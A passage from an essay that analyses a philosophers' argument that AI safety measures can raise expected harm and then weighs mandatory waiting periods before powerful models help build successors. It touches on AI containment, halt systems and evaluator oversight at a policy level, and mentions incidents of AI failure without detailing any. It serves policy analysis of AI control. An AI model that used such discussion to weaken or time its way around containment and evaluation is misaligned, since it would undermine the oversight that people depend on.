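A hypothetical calculation shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Suppose AI develops in stages, each with the same chance of failure, and development ends at the first failure. A failure at the first stage does 1 unit of harm, and the harm doubles with each later stage.

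| Chance of failure at each stage | Chance of any failure in five stages | Expected harm over five stages | Expected harm if development never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 99% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 83% | 3.3 | infinite |
| 10% | 41% | 2.2 | infinite |
| 1% | 5% | 0.3 | infinite |

The philosophers conclude that if development never ends, some failure is certain, and making each stage safer always increases the expected harm or leaves it infinite. The harm then has a Pareto tail, because it doubles at each stage while the chance of getting that far shrinks by a fixed proportion. Over five stages, modest safety measures still increase the expected harm, which more than doubles when the risk per stage is cut from 80% to 30%. But cutting the risk to 1% makes the expected harm much lower than it would be with no safety measures.

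Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. First, every safeguard depends on people and devices with limited reliability, which they call bottlenecks. Second, near-perfect safety requires fine control, but almost any misuse of great power does damage. Third, if AI's abilities to protect and to harm grow together, the balance between them will fluctuate, and the ability to harm will sometimes be greater.

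These are good reasons to expect some remaining risk, but that risk leads to certain failure only if exposure continues for long enough. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of a failure is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. People could also stop developing more powerful systems, which Cappelen and colleagues list among the replies that deserve further study.

Those who favour mitigation reject the second premise. They hope to make failures less harmful, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers reply that damage is harder to repair than to cause, and that deaths cannot be reversed. They add that mitigation can widen the range of times at which a failure might occur. If harm doubles every year, a failure certain to come in year 5 does 2⁵ = 32 units of harm. If it is equally likely to come in year 3 or year 7, the average year is still 5, but the average harm is (8 +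 128)/2 = 68 units.

They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antiviral drugs, unless it encourages faster AI development. They compare such mitigation to handles fixed to the rock, which could be a great idea because the climber can grab them as she falls. They also grant that if there is a maximum amount of harm, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it.

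One objection to the third premise is that a failure teaches people how to prevent the next one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies again to every later climb, but admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks that one severe failure would end all climbing. Another objection is that AI's benefits may outweigh the final disaster, which they consider a dangerous gamble.

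A further objection concerns attacks that nobody can stop. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, then saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. The philosophers agree that such cases need a more careful calculation, but they point out that an AI industry that looks safe may attract more money and reach the disaster sooner.

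The philosophers' argument leaves out what people can learn from smaller failures before a "first failure" as they define it. OpenAI's published incidents fell far short of the 10,000 deaths in that definition, and the company tightened its containment afterwards. Small failures can therefore help people prevent or limit a large one if someone reports them.

The philosophers acknowledge exceptions to the fourth premise, such as keeping a promise even when that makes things worse, but think it "a bit desperate" to rely on them here.

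The argument is strongest against a safeguard that mainly lets a company release a more powerful system. Such a release resembles risk compensation by an organisation. Anthropic's classifiers could have this effect if the company would otherwise have held Claude Opus 4 back. The argument is weaker against a measure that limits the harm of a failure, such as OpenAI's central halt system, or one that slows the growth of AI's power, as a waiting period is meant to do.

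### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. In July, AI company employees had already asked the US government to support a way to pace AI development. MINT's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) records 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

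The wait before a model can help improve its successor gives people time to look for problems that the first tests missed, so its length should depend on how long that search takes. METR's assessment of Anthropic ran for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. A 60-day wait would have ended before the evaluators finished, and a 90-day wait would have left 12 days to act on their findings. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so a fuller examination might take longer.

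Delays slow progress. If a company produces a new model every four months and stops all work on the next one during the delay, a two-month delay cuts its pace to two-thirds and a three-month delay cuts it to 57%. A company that AI had made twice as fast would still be 1.33 or 1.14 times as fast as before the acceleration with these delays. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could continue with older models. People who would benefit from new medicines or safer software would also have to wait longer for them.

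Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The worry has some basis, since a rich company can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. The wait, however, would most burden whichever company has the strongest model. Whether it also burdened smaller rivals would depend on how the law defined "much stronger". A company that was only catching up would avoid the wait if the law compared its new model with the most capable model in the world, but not if the law compared it with the company's own previous model.

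A voluntary wait would not require writing that definition, but a company that waited alone could lose its lead to one that did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share-offering documents to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Countries face the same problem, since an American law would not delay a laboratory elsewhere.

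A fixed number of days can also become too short as models take on longer tasks. If evaluators need to watch a model complete 20 one-day tasks in a row, they need 20 days. If each task takes five days, they need 100, more than the longest wait Amodei suggests. Evaluators could run the tasks in parallel, but they would miss problems that appear only over a long series. A law could instead end the wait when the evaluators finish, with a maximum to prevent indefinite delay. It would then have to specify what happens if they reach the maximum and still cannot rule out a danger.
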